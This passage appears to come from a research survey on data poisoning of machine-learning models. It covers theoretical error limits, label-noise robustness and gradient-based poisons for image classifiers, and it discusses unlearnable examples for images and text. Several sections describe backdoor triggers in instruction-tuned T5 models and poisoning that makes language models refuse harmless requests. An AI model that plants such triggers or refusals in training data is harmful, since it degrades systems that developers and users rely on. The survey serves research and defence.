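A set of 110 training emails labelled as spam might consist of 90 ordinary spam emails, 10 newsletters and 10 invoices. If rule A is right, the adversary added the invoices, and if rule B is right, it added the newsletters. The adversary can do the same with the legitimate mail, so the training data are identical under both rules. More data or a better algorithm doesn't help, because the data don't favour either rule. However the filter treats newsletters and invoices, it will get 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail wrong under at least one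 of the rules.

The result assumes that each training example has the same fixed chance of coming from the adversary, who can choose the whole example, including its input. The adversary also knows the right rule and has unlimited computing power. The learner has only the data, and its guarantee must hold for every possible mix of inputs. A learner may do better on an actual dataset, where no disputed group makes up the share of inputs the adversary needs.

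The limit above also assumes that the learner gives one fixed answer for each input. Kearns and Li remarked that their results still hold if the learner tosses coins, but this is wrong for that limit. A filter that tosses a coin for every newsletter and invoice gets half of them wrong under either rule, so its error is 5%. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that learners that use chance can achieve this halved error in general, from a reasonable amount of data.

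Blanc also gives limits for an adversary who can change only labels but can choose which ones, as in label flipping. If this adversary flips a share η of the labels, the best guarantee is an error of 2η for a deterministic learner and η for a randomized one. Flipping 5% of the labels can therefore force a deterministic learner to an error of 10%. For example, if one kind of email makes up 10% of the mail, the adversary can relabel half of it, and the learner cannot tell which half is labeled correctly. The adversary needs fewer examples than in Kearns and Li's model because each flip removes a correct example as well as adding a wrong one.

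According to *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), classical work of this kind covers only adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate, not those who want errors on chosen inputs. It is therefore a theory of availability poisoning, but it describes only the damage that even the best learner cannot rule out. An ordinary learner can suffer much more. ALFA reduced RBF classifiers to guessing by flipping an average of 11% of their training labels, while the best learner's error at that rate would be limited to 22%. The comparison is rough because the theory assumes that some rule available to the learner is perfectly accurate on clean data.

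### How deep networks tolerate random errors

Deep networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network was still more than 90% accurate with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks exceeded 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one.

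The errors were spread evenly across the wrong labels, so they largely cancelled out. In the MNIST test, there were 100 random labels for every correct one, and about 10 of those 100 were also right by chance, since there are ten digits. The right digit therefore got about 11 of every 101 labels, and each of the nine wrong digits got about 10. The wrong labels together nearly always outnumbered the right one, but the right one was still more common than any single wrong label.

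Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Noisier data also required more clean examples. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were 50. Losing clean examples reduced accuracy more than gaining mislabeled ones, which matters because an attacker who replaces answers does both.

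Later theory supports these findings. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. It proves that, with enough data, certain deep networks become as accurate as any classifier can be if the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This threshold is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, just above the 89% of wrong labels in the hardest MNIST test.

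None of this protects against an adversary, because Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that nobody was choosing the errors, and the proof by Priebe and colleagues requires the errors to be spread evenly.

### Is a refusal a flipped label?

Replacing a helpful answer with a refusal is much like flipping a label, because the input stays the same and the output becomes wrong. But a request for a birthday poem has many good answers, so there is no single right answer that could remain more common than the wrong ones.

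One way around this is to sort responses into two classes, answers and refusals. For a harmless request, "answer" is the right label and a refusal is a flip. With only two classes, every replacement adds to the same wrong class, even when the attacker picks the instructions at random, as in the OPT experiment. The tolerance for 100 bad labels per good one depends on errors spreading across many wrong classes, so it does not apply here. At best, a model could tolerate refusals in just under half of the examples for each kind of request.

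Even that may be too optimistic, because a language model chooses tokens, not classes. Suppose that 20% of the responses to one kind of request are refusals that all begin with the same word, and the other 80% are good answers split equally among ten other first words, so that each of those words has a probability of 8%. A model that always picks the most probable token would start a refusal, although good answers are four times as common. If it sampled from the probabilities instead, it would refuse about 20% of the time. Rolnick and colleagues found that the right label must be more common than any single wrong one. That condition still seems to hold, but it applies to the opening words of a response as well as to its class.

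The theory of chosen flips applies more easily to instruction data, because the attacks on chosen topics concentrated refusals on one group of requests, just as the attacker in the email example concentrates flips on one word.

The argument behind the Kearns–Li limit also works for free text, since it needs only two rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose questions about medicine make up 10% of harmless requests. If an attacker replaced half of the answers to these questions (5% of all answers) with refusals, the data would support refusing the questions as much as answering them.

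The proof assumes that the learner has no information besides the data, but a developer knows that most medical questions deserve an answer, and pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about how people answer them. The exact limit therefore does not carry over. It also would not explain how a little poison could cause mass refusal. For an error rate e of 50%, e/(1 + e) is one third, so even if the learner had no other information, the theorem would not show that an adversary with a few percent of the data could cause that much error.

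### What counts as a clean label in free text

A careful reviewer can see that a flipped label is wrong, so attackers who expect a review use clean-label poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) define this strictly for instruction data. The output must be correct and valid, so that the poison would still work if the developer replaced the attacker's outputs with their own. The SpamBayes attack passes this test because anyone who relabelled the attack emails would still call them spam.

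A refusal of an ordinary harmless request fails the stricter standard, because a developer who wrote a new response would answer the request and so remove the poison. The refusal does meet the looser standard of Shu and colleagues.

Good reviewers can disagree about whether a model should refuse a request, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine. Whether a refusal counts as a clean example then depends on the developer's policy. Classifier labels can be ambiguous too, but written refusal policies are choices that vary between developers.

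Other attacks on instruction data leave the response unchanged. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* describes one that changes only the instruction, for example by rewriting it in a biblical style. Checking the responses would not reveal this kind of poisoning.

### Wrong outputs on unseen tasks

Wan and colleagues tested clean-label poison and dirty-label poison, in which the output can be wrong. They instruction-tuned Google's T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the model to make mistakes whenever a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", appeared in the input, including on tasks the attacker had not poisoned.

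In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on ten datasets for judging whether a text is positive or negative, or whether it is abusive, with about 500 examples each. The attacker spread 100 poisoned examples across five of these datasets, making up about 2% of the total. The test used negative texts from 13 other datasets, all containing the trigger phrase. With dirty-label poison, the model classified 92.8% of them as positive. Clean-label poison was weaker, causing errors on 55.6% of the texts when the attacker used 100 poisoned examples and 77.6% when the attacker used 400. Accuracy on other inputs did not fall.

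The researchers chose the poisoned examples with a score that favoured texts that repeated the phrase and were likely to be misjudged by a model. With 100 dirty-label examples, selecting by score caused far more errors than random selection on unseen tasks about abuse (70.7%, against 37.7%), but fewer on unseen tasks about sentiment (69.2%, against 83.8%).

A second experiment came closer to denial of service. It used 756 training tasks, including translation, summarising and answering questions, and tested the model on 119 others. The attacker wanted any task to fail if the input contained the phrase. In one version the poisoned examples had random words as outputs, and in the other the output was always the phrase. Adding the phrase to test inputs lowered the model's score by an average of 20.0 points in the first version and 39.3 points in the second. This fits the theory of label noise,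 in which scattered errors partly cancel out and errors in one direction add up.

The poisoned model often did not repeat the phrase as it had been trained to. Its outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model, and were mostly meaningless. A user would notice this failure at once but can mistake a polite refusal for caution.

The poison also had to cover many kinds of task. With 756 poisoned examples in just two tasks, the score fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost when the phrase was added. When the researchers spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points. Five poisoned examples per task were almost as effective as larger numbers, and according to the paper's abstract, such failures require at least about 100 examples in total.

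Larger models were easier to poison in the first experiment but not in the second, where the drop was 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. Pretraining did not reliably protect the models, since a hundred poisoned examples were enough to make one treat the phrase "this talentless actor" as praise.

All of these failures depended on a trigger. On inputs without the phrase, the poisoned model in the second experiment scored 47.4, slightly above the clean model's 46.2, so this was a backdoor and not availability poisoning. The trigger probably also explains why so few poisoned examples were enough. Few ordinary training examples contain a particular name, so most of the examples containing the trigger may have been poisoned, with almost no correct outputs to counteract them.

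## Poisons computed by optimisation

Flipping a label leaves the input unchanged, but from 2012 researchers also computed new inputs, adjusting the pixels of an image until training on it did as much damage as possible. These attacks tackle the two-level problem directly. A handful of images badly damaged small linear classifiers, but deep networks at first lost very little accuracy. How much these results should reassure language model developers depends on whether the networks were hard to poison or the attacks were just weak.

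### From two levels to a gradient

The attacker needs to know how a small change to a poisoned image x would alter the trained model's loss on clean validation data. The answer is a gradient, a list with one slope for each pixel. Since x affects the loss only through the trained parameters w′, the gradient has two factors:

∂L(D_v, w′)/∂x = ∂L(D_v, w′)/∂w′ · ∂w′/∂x

The first factor is how the validation loss changes when the parameters change. Ordinary training computes slopes of this kind at every step, so this factor takes little compute. The second factor is how the parameters would change if the developer retrained with the altered image, and it accounts for nearly all the difficulty.

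For a very simple model, even the second factor is easy to calculate. Suppose the model is the average of 99 clean measurements and one poisoned one. Raising the poisoned value by 1 raises the average by 0.01, which the attacker can work out without recomputing the average. A neural network may have millions of parameters, so the attacker has to estimate how they would respond to a change in the poison.

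### One image against a support vector machine

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out the second factor exactly. The parameters of a trained support vector machine satisfy a known set of equations, and only some of the training examples determine its boundary. If a small change to the poisoned image doesn't alter which examples these are, the equations show how the boundary shifts.

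The classifier was trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The poisoned image began as an ordinary label flip, for example a 7 labelled "1". At that point the error rate was 2–5%, depending on the digits. Changing the pixels of this one image raised it to 15–20%. As the error rate rose, the lower stroke of the 7 straightened and looked more like a 1, which made the wrong label slightly more plausible.

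*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which reports the same experiments, explains that each single-image result was the best of five attempts with different starting images. Without this selection, the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error rate. Results also varied widely between runs because the datasets were so small. Biggio and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the training data.

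### Running the training backwards

The exact method does not extend to neural networks, where solving the equations takes far too much computation. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that traces the learner's updates in reverse to work out how the poisoned example influenced each one, without storing the whole history in memory. It requires only that training proceeds by smooth updates, as it does in neural networks, and it works with more than two classes.

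On MNIST, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The training sets were again small, with 1,000 images in these experiments and 200 in a demonstration using the digits 0, 4 and 9 in the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017).

Larger training sets seem harder to poison. Lu and colleagues (2022) kept the poison at 3% of the clean data and varied the number of training images. Both the back-gradient attack and the attack on support vector machines became less effective as the training set grew.

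### Full datasets and deep networks

Lu and colleagues then compared attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, again with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, a poison rate of 2.9%. Their own attack trained a second neural network to produce all the poisoned images together. These kept their original, correct labels, so it was a clean-label attack. The table gives the accuracy that each model lost, in percentage points:

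| Model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | Attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

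Convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, are deep networks designed for images. The back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) to poison the convolutional network trained on MNIST and barely affected it. The new attack took 75 hours on the same network. The back-gradient attack was too slow to run on CIFAR-10.

The older attacks were weak on deep networks partly because the loss of a deep network has many valleys. Retraining on slightly changed data may end in a different valley, and formulas that predict the effect of one training example become inaccurate. By contrast, the loss of a linear classifier is usually convex, so it has a single valley, and a small change to the data moves the bottom of that valley predictably.

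Some attackers had also simplified the problem by choosing poison that raised the loss on the training data, including the poison itself, instead of the loss on clean validation data. This is much easier to compute. But a model can have a high loss on the poison and still classify clean images well. When Lu and colleagues tried this simplification on the convolutional network, its accuracy on MNIST rose by 0.42 points.

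The attacker also has to anticipate how the developer's model will respond to the poison. When Lu and colleagues computed poison against a model that never retrained, the three-layer network lost only 0.02 points. It lost 1.50 points when the simulated developer took 20 training steps for each of the attacker's. Computing poison this way one image at a time is impractical when the budget allows more than a thousand images.

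A deep network may well be able to fit a few odd examples without changing its predictions on other inputs, whereas every example affects a linear classifier's single decision boundary. But these experiments cannot separate that effect from the weakness of the attacks, so they do not prove that deep networks are inherently robust.

### Which models can poison produce?

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first picked the parameters of a bad model, then asked how much poison it would take for training to produce them.

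Training can settle only where the gradient of the loss is zero, which means that the pulls of all the training examples cancel out. At the parameters of a bad model, the clean data pull towards something better, and the poison has to pull equally hard the other way. In logistic regression, there is a limit to how much a poisoned example can help. It has to be an example that the bad model gets right, and the more confidently a model gets an example right, the less it learns from it. This gives a minimum ratio of poisoned to clean examples:

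τ = ⟨w, g⟩ / 0.28

Here w is the bad model's parameters, g is the average gradient of the clean data at those parameters, and ⟨w, g⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.14, τ is 0.5, so the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones (a poison rate of one third) to produce the chosen model, however the poison is designed. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, any amount of poison is enough.

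Ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts a number, has no such threshold, because an attacker can make a single poisoned example shift the fit as far as they like. In the same way, one extreme enough value can move the average of 100 measurements by any amount.

In a small test with artificial data, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the poison reached the threshold, almost exactly as the theory predicted. For neural networks, the attack cannot succeed below the threshold, but exceeding it does not guarantee success.

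Lu and colleagues created target models by directly overwriting the parameters of trained models to damage them. They then computed poison whose gradient would cancel that of the clean data, and retrained each model from scratch. The middle column of the table gives τ, and the other columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last three columns are for poison equal to 3%, 10% and 100% of the clean data.

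| Model | Parameters overwritten | τ | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

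Thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 correspond to poison rates of 49% to 71%. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the formula for two classes because it matched their experiments better, but the minimum threshold they could prove is about four times lower for ten classes and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the proven minimum corresponds to a poison rate of about 20%.

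The threshold also applies only to reaching the chosen model exactly, and much less poison can do serious damage. With 3% poison, far below its threshold of 129%, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points, about two thirds of the loss from overwriting its parameters.

The same network had lost 5.54 points to the 2022 attack, and the convolutional network's loss on MNIST rose from 1.11 points to 9.55. Much of the apparent robustness of deep networks therefore came from the weakness of earlier attacks. But some of the gain came from unnatural images. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison within the range of values found in the clean images, the convolutional network lost 5.87 points instead of 9.55, and the three-layer network lost 3.25 instead of 6.10. They acknowledge that the attack assumes the attacker knows a lot, including the model's architecture and the clean training data.

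### Some data are much easier to poison

Even among linear classifiers, the damage depends heavily on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear support vector machines, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Most of the attacks did about equally well on any given dataset, but the best attack added 2.4 percentage points to the error rate for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, 6.6 points for 4 and 9, and 31.9 points for sorting the Enron emails into spam and legitimate mail.

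Suya and colleagues explain this with three properties of the data, measured along the direction in which the clean classifier separates the classes. Data are harder to poison if the class averages are far apart, the examples in each class lie close together, and the attacker has little room to place extreme examples. The distance between the averages was 6.25 standard deviations for the digits 1 and 7, which covered 23% of the range open to the attacker, but only 1.18 standard deviations for Enron, which covered 1%.

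These properties limit the damage because training finds the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The classifier that would have been learned from clean data alone is always a candidate, so the trained classifier's total loss cannot be higher than that one's. The error rate after poisoning is therefore at most the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, plus the poison budget times the largest loss it could have on a permitted poisoned example.

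Suppose the clean loss is 0.02, the budget is 3%, and the worst permitted example has a loss of 5. The error rate can then be at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17, or 17%. If the worst example could have a loss of 50, the limit would be above 100% and therefore uninformative. The clean loss is lower when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and the worst example's loss is lower when the attacker can only add examples from a small range.

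High accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to robustness. After Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the clean error rate was 0.2%, but poisoning added 33.1 points. Adult, a census dataset, had a clean error rate of 21.5%, and poisoning added only 3.2 points. The researchers note that their results on real data show a correlation and don't prove that these properties cause the differences.

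The Enron result is consistent with the success of the very long attack emails against SpamBayes, since a spammer can put almost any words in an email, in any quantity. Instruction data give an attacker similar freedom, but nobody has a single direction along which to measure that freedom in free text.

Pretraining can make the data easier to separate. Suya and colleagues fed photographs of trucks and ships through pretrained networks and trained a linear classifier on the features, the numbers computed from each image. Better networks gave better-separated features and smaller increases in error from poisoning. The correlation between the increase in error and each of their two measures of separation was −0.98. The pattern was similar when the pretraining data contained no trucks or ships.

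### Poisoning a pretrained model

This setting is closer to instruction tuning, which also starts from a pretrained model. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied it in most detail. The paper assumed that the pretrained network was clean. The developer froze it and trained only a final linear layer (the head) on CIFAR-10, and the attacker poisoned the data for that training.

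They compared two versions. In what they call fine-tuning, the network had already seen the same CIFAR-10 images, without labels, during pretraining. In transfer learning, it had been through pretraining on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. With 1,500 poisoned images added to 50,000 clean ones, the losses of accuracy in percentage points were:

| | Fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
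| Clean accuracy | 89.71% | 93.03% |
| Attacker may change pixels without limit | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images must stay close to real ones | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Images matched to harmful features | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Attacker sets the features directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |

Starting from a clean pretrained model did not protect against an attacker who faced no limits on the poisoned images. But these images looked like noise, with values about 100 times larger than normal in fine-tuning and 290 times larger in transfer learning, so a developer who looked at the data at all would notice them. When the images had to resemble real ones, most of the damage disappeared.

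The last two rows show that the difficulty lies in turning harmful features into images. An attacker who could insert such features straight into the head's training data would need only small changes to ruin the head. In practice the attacker has to supply an image, and Lu and colleagues found it hard to make a natural-looking one that produced the right features. Their best method searched for images that matched the harmful features while staying fairly close to real photographs. In transfer learning, about 12% of the images it produced had abnormally large values, and without these the loss fell from 21.53 points to 7.21.

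Transfer learning was more vulnerable in every row. Lu and colleagues suggest that the change of dataset between the two stages is a large factor. If so, instruction tuning could be vulnerable too, because its conversations often differ a good deal from the pretraining text. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing datasets, because the transfer experiments also used a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18) and a different pretraining method.

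Lu and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with the finding that better features make linear classifiers more robust, since poisoning did more damage to the network with the higher clean accuracy. The two results may still be compatible. Suya and colleagues kept the poison within the range of clean features and compared networks on how well they separated the classes. Lu and colleagues did not measure separation, which cannot be inferred from clean accuracy.

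Another test used a vision transformer, which shares its basic architecture with today's language models. Its clean accuracy was 98.90%, and it lost 40.12 points to unrestricted images but 4.28 to restricted ones, almost the same as ResNet-50. The setting still differs from instruction tuning, because a linear head can only reweight features that the frozen network already computes, while instruction tuning usually changes parameters throughout the model, either directly or through an adapter.

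### Why the refusal experiments needed no gradients

The poison in the experiments that taught models to refuse harmless requests was ordinary English text. Nobody computed how a small change to a poisoned example would affect the trained model, and Zhang and colleagues did not even have access to the parameters of the models they attacked.

The classical attacks could hardly have worked under those conditions, because the attacker must be able to compute the gradients of the target model or a good substitute. When Lu and colleagues computed poison against logistic regression and used it on the convolutional network, accuracy fell by 0.27 points, compared with 1.11 for poison computed against that network. Poison computed against the convolutional network did work on the simpler models, so a substitute can be good enough if the attacker chooses it well.

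The method is also a poor fit for text. It follows the gradient in small steps, which works for pixel values but not for discrete words. Lu and colleagues had trouble turning harmful features back into natural images, and this would probably be harder with sentences, which must also be grammatical and make sense.

The most important difference is what the attacker wants. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish error-generic attacks, in which any wrong answer will do, from error-specific attacks, in which the attacker wants particular wrong answers. In an error-specific attack, the attacker relabels the validation data with the desired errors and tries to minimise the model's loss on them. Either kind can be indiscriminate. Causing mass refusal is an indiscriminate, error-specific attack, since the attacker wants the same kind of wrong response to every request.

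An attacker who wants a classifier to be wrong in general, while every poisoned image keeps its correct label, has no obvious example to add and has to search for one by solving the two-level problem. Refusals are easier to induce because the attacker already knows what they look like, and training on them makes them more probable. The developer's own training therefore serves the attacker's goal, which is clear without computing the second factor of the gradient. However, the attack is harder to conceal, because anyone who reads the example can see what it teaches.

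The reachability thresholds offer language models little protection either. They concern one exact set of parameters, but many different sets would produce the refusals an attacker wants. The provable minimum also shrinks as the number of classes grows. If each token counted as one example, the formula would give a minimum about 26 times lower for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens than for two classes.

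In classical poisoning research, a small number of natural-looking, correctly labelled examples has done only limited damage to deep networks whose other training data is clean. So making a language model worse in general, using only good answers to ordinary questions, would probably be at least as hard.

There is no sign that the same robustness explains why the OPT experiment produced few informative refusals, or that a better-computed poison would have produced more. Plain text worked against GPT-3.5, though not GPT-4o, once the training data contained no good answers to compete with the refusals. The mix of refusals and good answers in the training data therefore probably matters more to a language model's availability than how hard it is to optimise a poison.

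## Unlearnable examples, from images to text

An attacker who adds a few poisoned images to a large clean dataset has to overcome the influence of all the clean ones. A data owner who wants to stop strangers from training on their photographs or writing has an easier task, because they can alter every example before publishing it and leave no clean copies to scrape. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, describe them as conceptually similar to availability poisoning. The main difference is that unlearnable examples are meant to protect data rather than sabotage a model, though Li and colleagues warn that the methods could also be used maliciously.

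The altered data must still be useful to people. For small images, researchers usually change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people rarely notice.

### Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise, which makes training images too easy to learn from. They computed it by solving:

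min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the noise added to the image, f_θ is a network with parameters θ, L is the loss and ε is the limit on the noise. The procedure trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise on every image to lower the loss further, and repeats this until the network classifies almost all the noisy images correctly. Both levels minimise the same training loss, whereas the classical attacker's outer problem maximises a loss on clean data.

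An image with a very low loss has little influence on training. With cross-entropy, an example's effect on the score of its correct class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. If the noise raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the effect shrinks to a fiftieth.

The owner can compute separate noise for each image or one noise pattern for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached about 95% accuracy on clean test images. Its accuracy was 19.93% when the training images had separate noise and 16.42% when they had one pattern per class. Random guessing would give 10%. The owner doesn't need to know which network the trainer will use, because noise computed with ResNet-18 also limited the accuracy of three other networks to between 13% and 29%.

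Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, went in the opposite direction and computed error-maximising noise:

max over δ of the sum of L(F(x_i + δ_i; θ*), y_i)

F is again a network, and θ* denotes its parameters after training on clean images. These parameters stay fixed, so the noise can be computed without working out how it would affect retraining. The resulting images are ordinary adversarial examples, with small changes that make a trained network misclassify them. The owner publishes them with their correct labels.

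This noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. In the same test, error-minimising noise lowered it to 19.85%, and random noise only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63%, or to 1.45% when the noise pushed all the images of a class towards the same wrong class.

Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising noise, but networks still learned well when each image had its own noise pattern. Fowl and colleagues optimised each image for 250 steps instead of 20 and accounted for the random changes that developers often make to images during training. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

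### What the network learns instead

The usual explanation is that the noise creates a shortcut, an easy way to reduce the training loss, so the model fits the noise and does badly once it is absent (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *To See is Not to Learn*). If every photograph of a cat had the same faint stripe, a network could label the training set correctly without learning what cats look like.

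Several of the experiments by Huang and colleagues support this. Random noise has no meaning, yet it stopped useful learning after about 15 epochs when all the images in a class had the same noise pattern. Accuracy was still only 19.19% when the noise covered only a randomly placed patch a quarter of the image's size. With a patch one sixteenth of the image's size, accuracy was 87.23%.

They also tested more directly whether a network had learned to rely on the noise. If it had, adding the "ship" pattern to a clean picture of a dog should make it answer "ship". With error-minimising noise, this happened in around three quarters of cases, but only when at least 80% of the training images had carried the noise. The network seems to rely heavily on the noise only when most of the training data contain it.

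A network should also learn an easy cue early in training. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, a 2022 comparison of error-minimising, error-maximising and random noise, reports a finding that fits this prediction.

The explanation works less well for noise computed separately for each image. Huang and colleagues write that such noise has no explicit connection with the label. They suggest that the network ignores these images, rather than learning a cue from them, because their loss is already low.

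Error-maximising noise is harder still to explain as an irrelevant cue. A network that had learned only such a cue would guess when the cue was missing, and its accuracy would be about 10%. The network's actual accuracy was 6.25%, which suggests that it had learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise adds features that networks associate with another class. If an image of a hen gains the features of an ostrich but keeps the label "hen", the network learns to call ostriches hens.

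To test this, they relabelled each altered image with the class the original network mistook it for. Networks trained on the relabelled images did almost as well on clean test images as networks trained on clean data. In effect, error-maximising noise flips the label for the network, but a human checker cannot see this because the label still looks correct.

### When part of the data stays clean

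Both kinds of noise lose most of their effect if the trainer also has clean data. Huang and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and compared a network trained on everything with one trained on the clean images alone. With separate noise for each image, the accuracies were:

| Share of images altered | All images | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
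| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Even when 80% of the images were altered, training on the remaining 10,000 clean ones gave an accuracy above 84%. Adding the altered images raised accuracy slightly at every proportion tested, so they were not completely unlearnable. Fowl and colleagues likewise found that a trainer with a partly altered dataset would have done just as well without the altered images.

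This can still count as success for an owner, whose images contribute almost nothing to the stranger's model. But an attacker who wants to ruin the model has failed, because altering 20% of the data lowered the network's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

The result is different if the altered images include every example of one class. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images, adding the same noise pattern to each, the network misclassified almost all birds but still recognised the other classes. In a dataset of photographs of 10,575 people, they altered the pictures of 50. A face-recognition model then identified those 50 people only 16% of the time, against 86% for the others. For refusals on chosen topics, too, the share of poison among similar examples seemed to matter more than its share of the whole dataset.

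The same face model could still judge fairly well whether two photographs of those 50 people showed the same person. It had learned general features of faces from the other 10,525 people and could apply them to the 50 whose names it had failed to learn. A pretrained model has a similar advantage, because it starts with features learned from data the owner never altered.

### Training methods that undo the noise

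A trainer whose images have all been altered can change the training method. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, raised accuracy from about 20% to 58.51% when each image had its own error-minimising noise. It hardly helped when all images in a class shared one noise pattern (17.63% accuracy). Three other ways of varying the images also did little against shared patterns, with accuracies of at most 23%.

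Adversarial training worked better. At every step, the trainer changes each image slightly in the way that most increases the loss, then trains on the result, so the network cannot depend on faint patterns. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this restored accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images to about 85%. The noise may not account for all of the remaining ten-point gap, since adversarial training tends to lower accuracy even on clean data. Tripling the permitted size of the noise lowered accuracy only to 79% and made the changes easier to see.

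Adversarial examples can ruin a network or protect it, depending on whether they change during training. Fowl and colleagues explain that adversarial training keeps recomputing the changes to the images as the network learns, which makes the network insensitive to small changes in general. The noise a data owner adds is fixed, so the network only has to fit that particular version of each image.

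*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) attributes the failure under adversarial training to noise that lowers the ordinary loss but not the adversarial one. To address this, it adds a third level to the optimisation, in which the owner chooses noise that keeps the loss low even after the trainer has made the worst permitted change. According to *To See is Not to Learn*, later studies have also partly bypassed unlearnable images by training the model again afterwards, starting from a strongly pretrained model, or cleaning the images with an image generator.

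Pretraining matters most for language models. A network that starts from random parameters can learn only from the altered data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues point out that a pretrained model can use what it learned earlier to interpret an altered example, and so fit the data without using the planted shortcut.

### Misleading words in text

A word can't be changed by a barely visible amount, so methods for text replace or insert words, or rewrite whole sentences. In *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023), Li, Liu and Gao adapted error-minimising noise to text. Their method uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement word would make each example easiest to fit. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) reports that, because the search is slow, the method had worked only on small, older models, such as BERT, and on a few thousand examples.

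Java and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, RegText, that needs no model at all. It looks for words that are closely associated with one label but rare in the dataset. In film reviews, for instance, a famous director's name may occur mostly in positive reviews, although it does not make a review positive. RegText scores each word w for a label y by:

score(w, y) = PMI(w, y) − λ log₂(1 + F_w)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often the word and label occur together than they would by chance. F_w is the number of times the word occurs, and λ, which the researchers set to 2, controls the penalty for common words. The penalty removes words such as "good" that actually indicate the label. RegText then inserts the highest-scoring words at random places in the examples and leaves the labels unchanged. For film reviews it used one word per class, which closely resembles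 image noise with one pattern per class.

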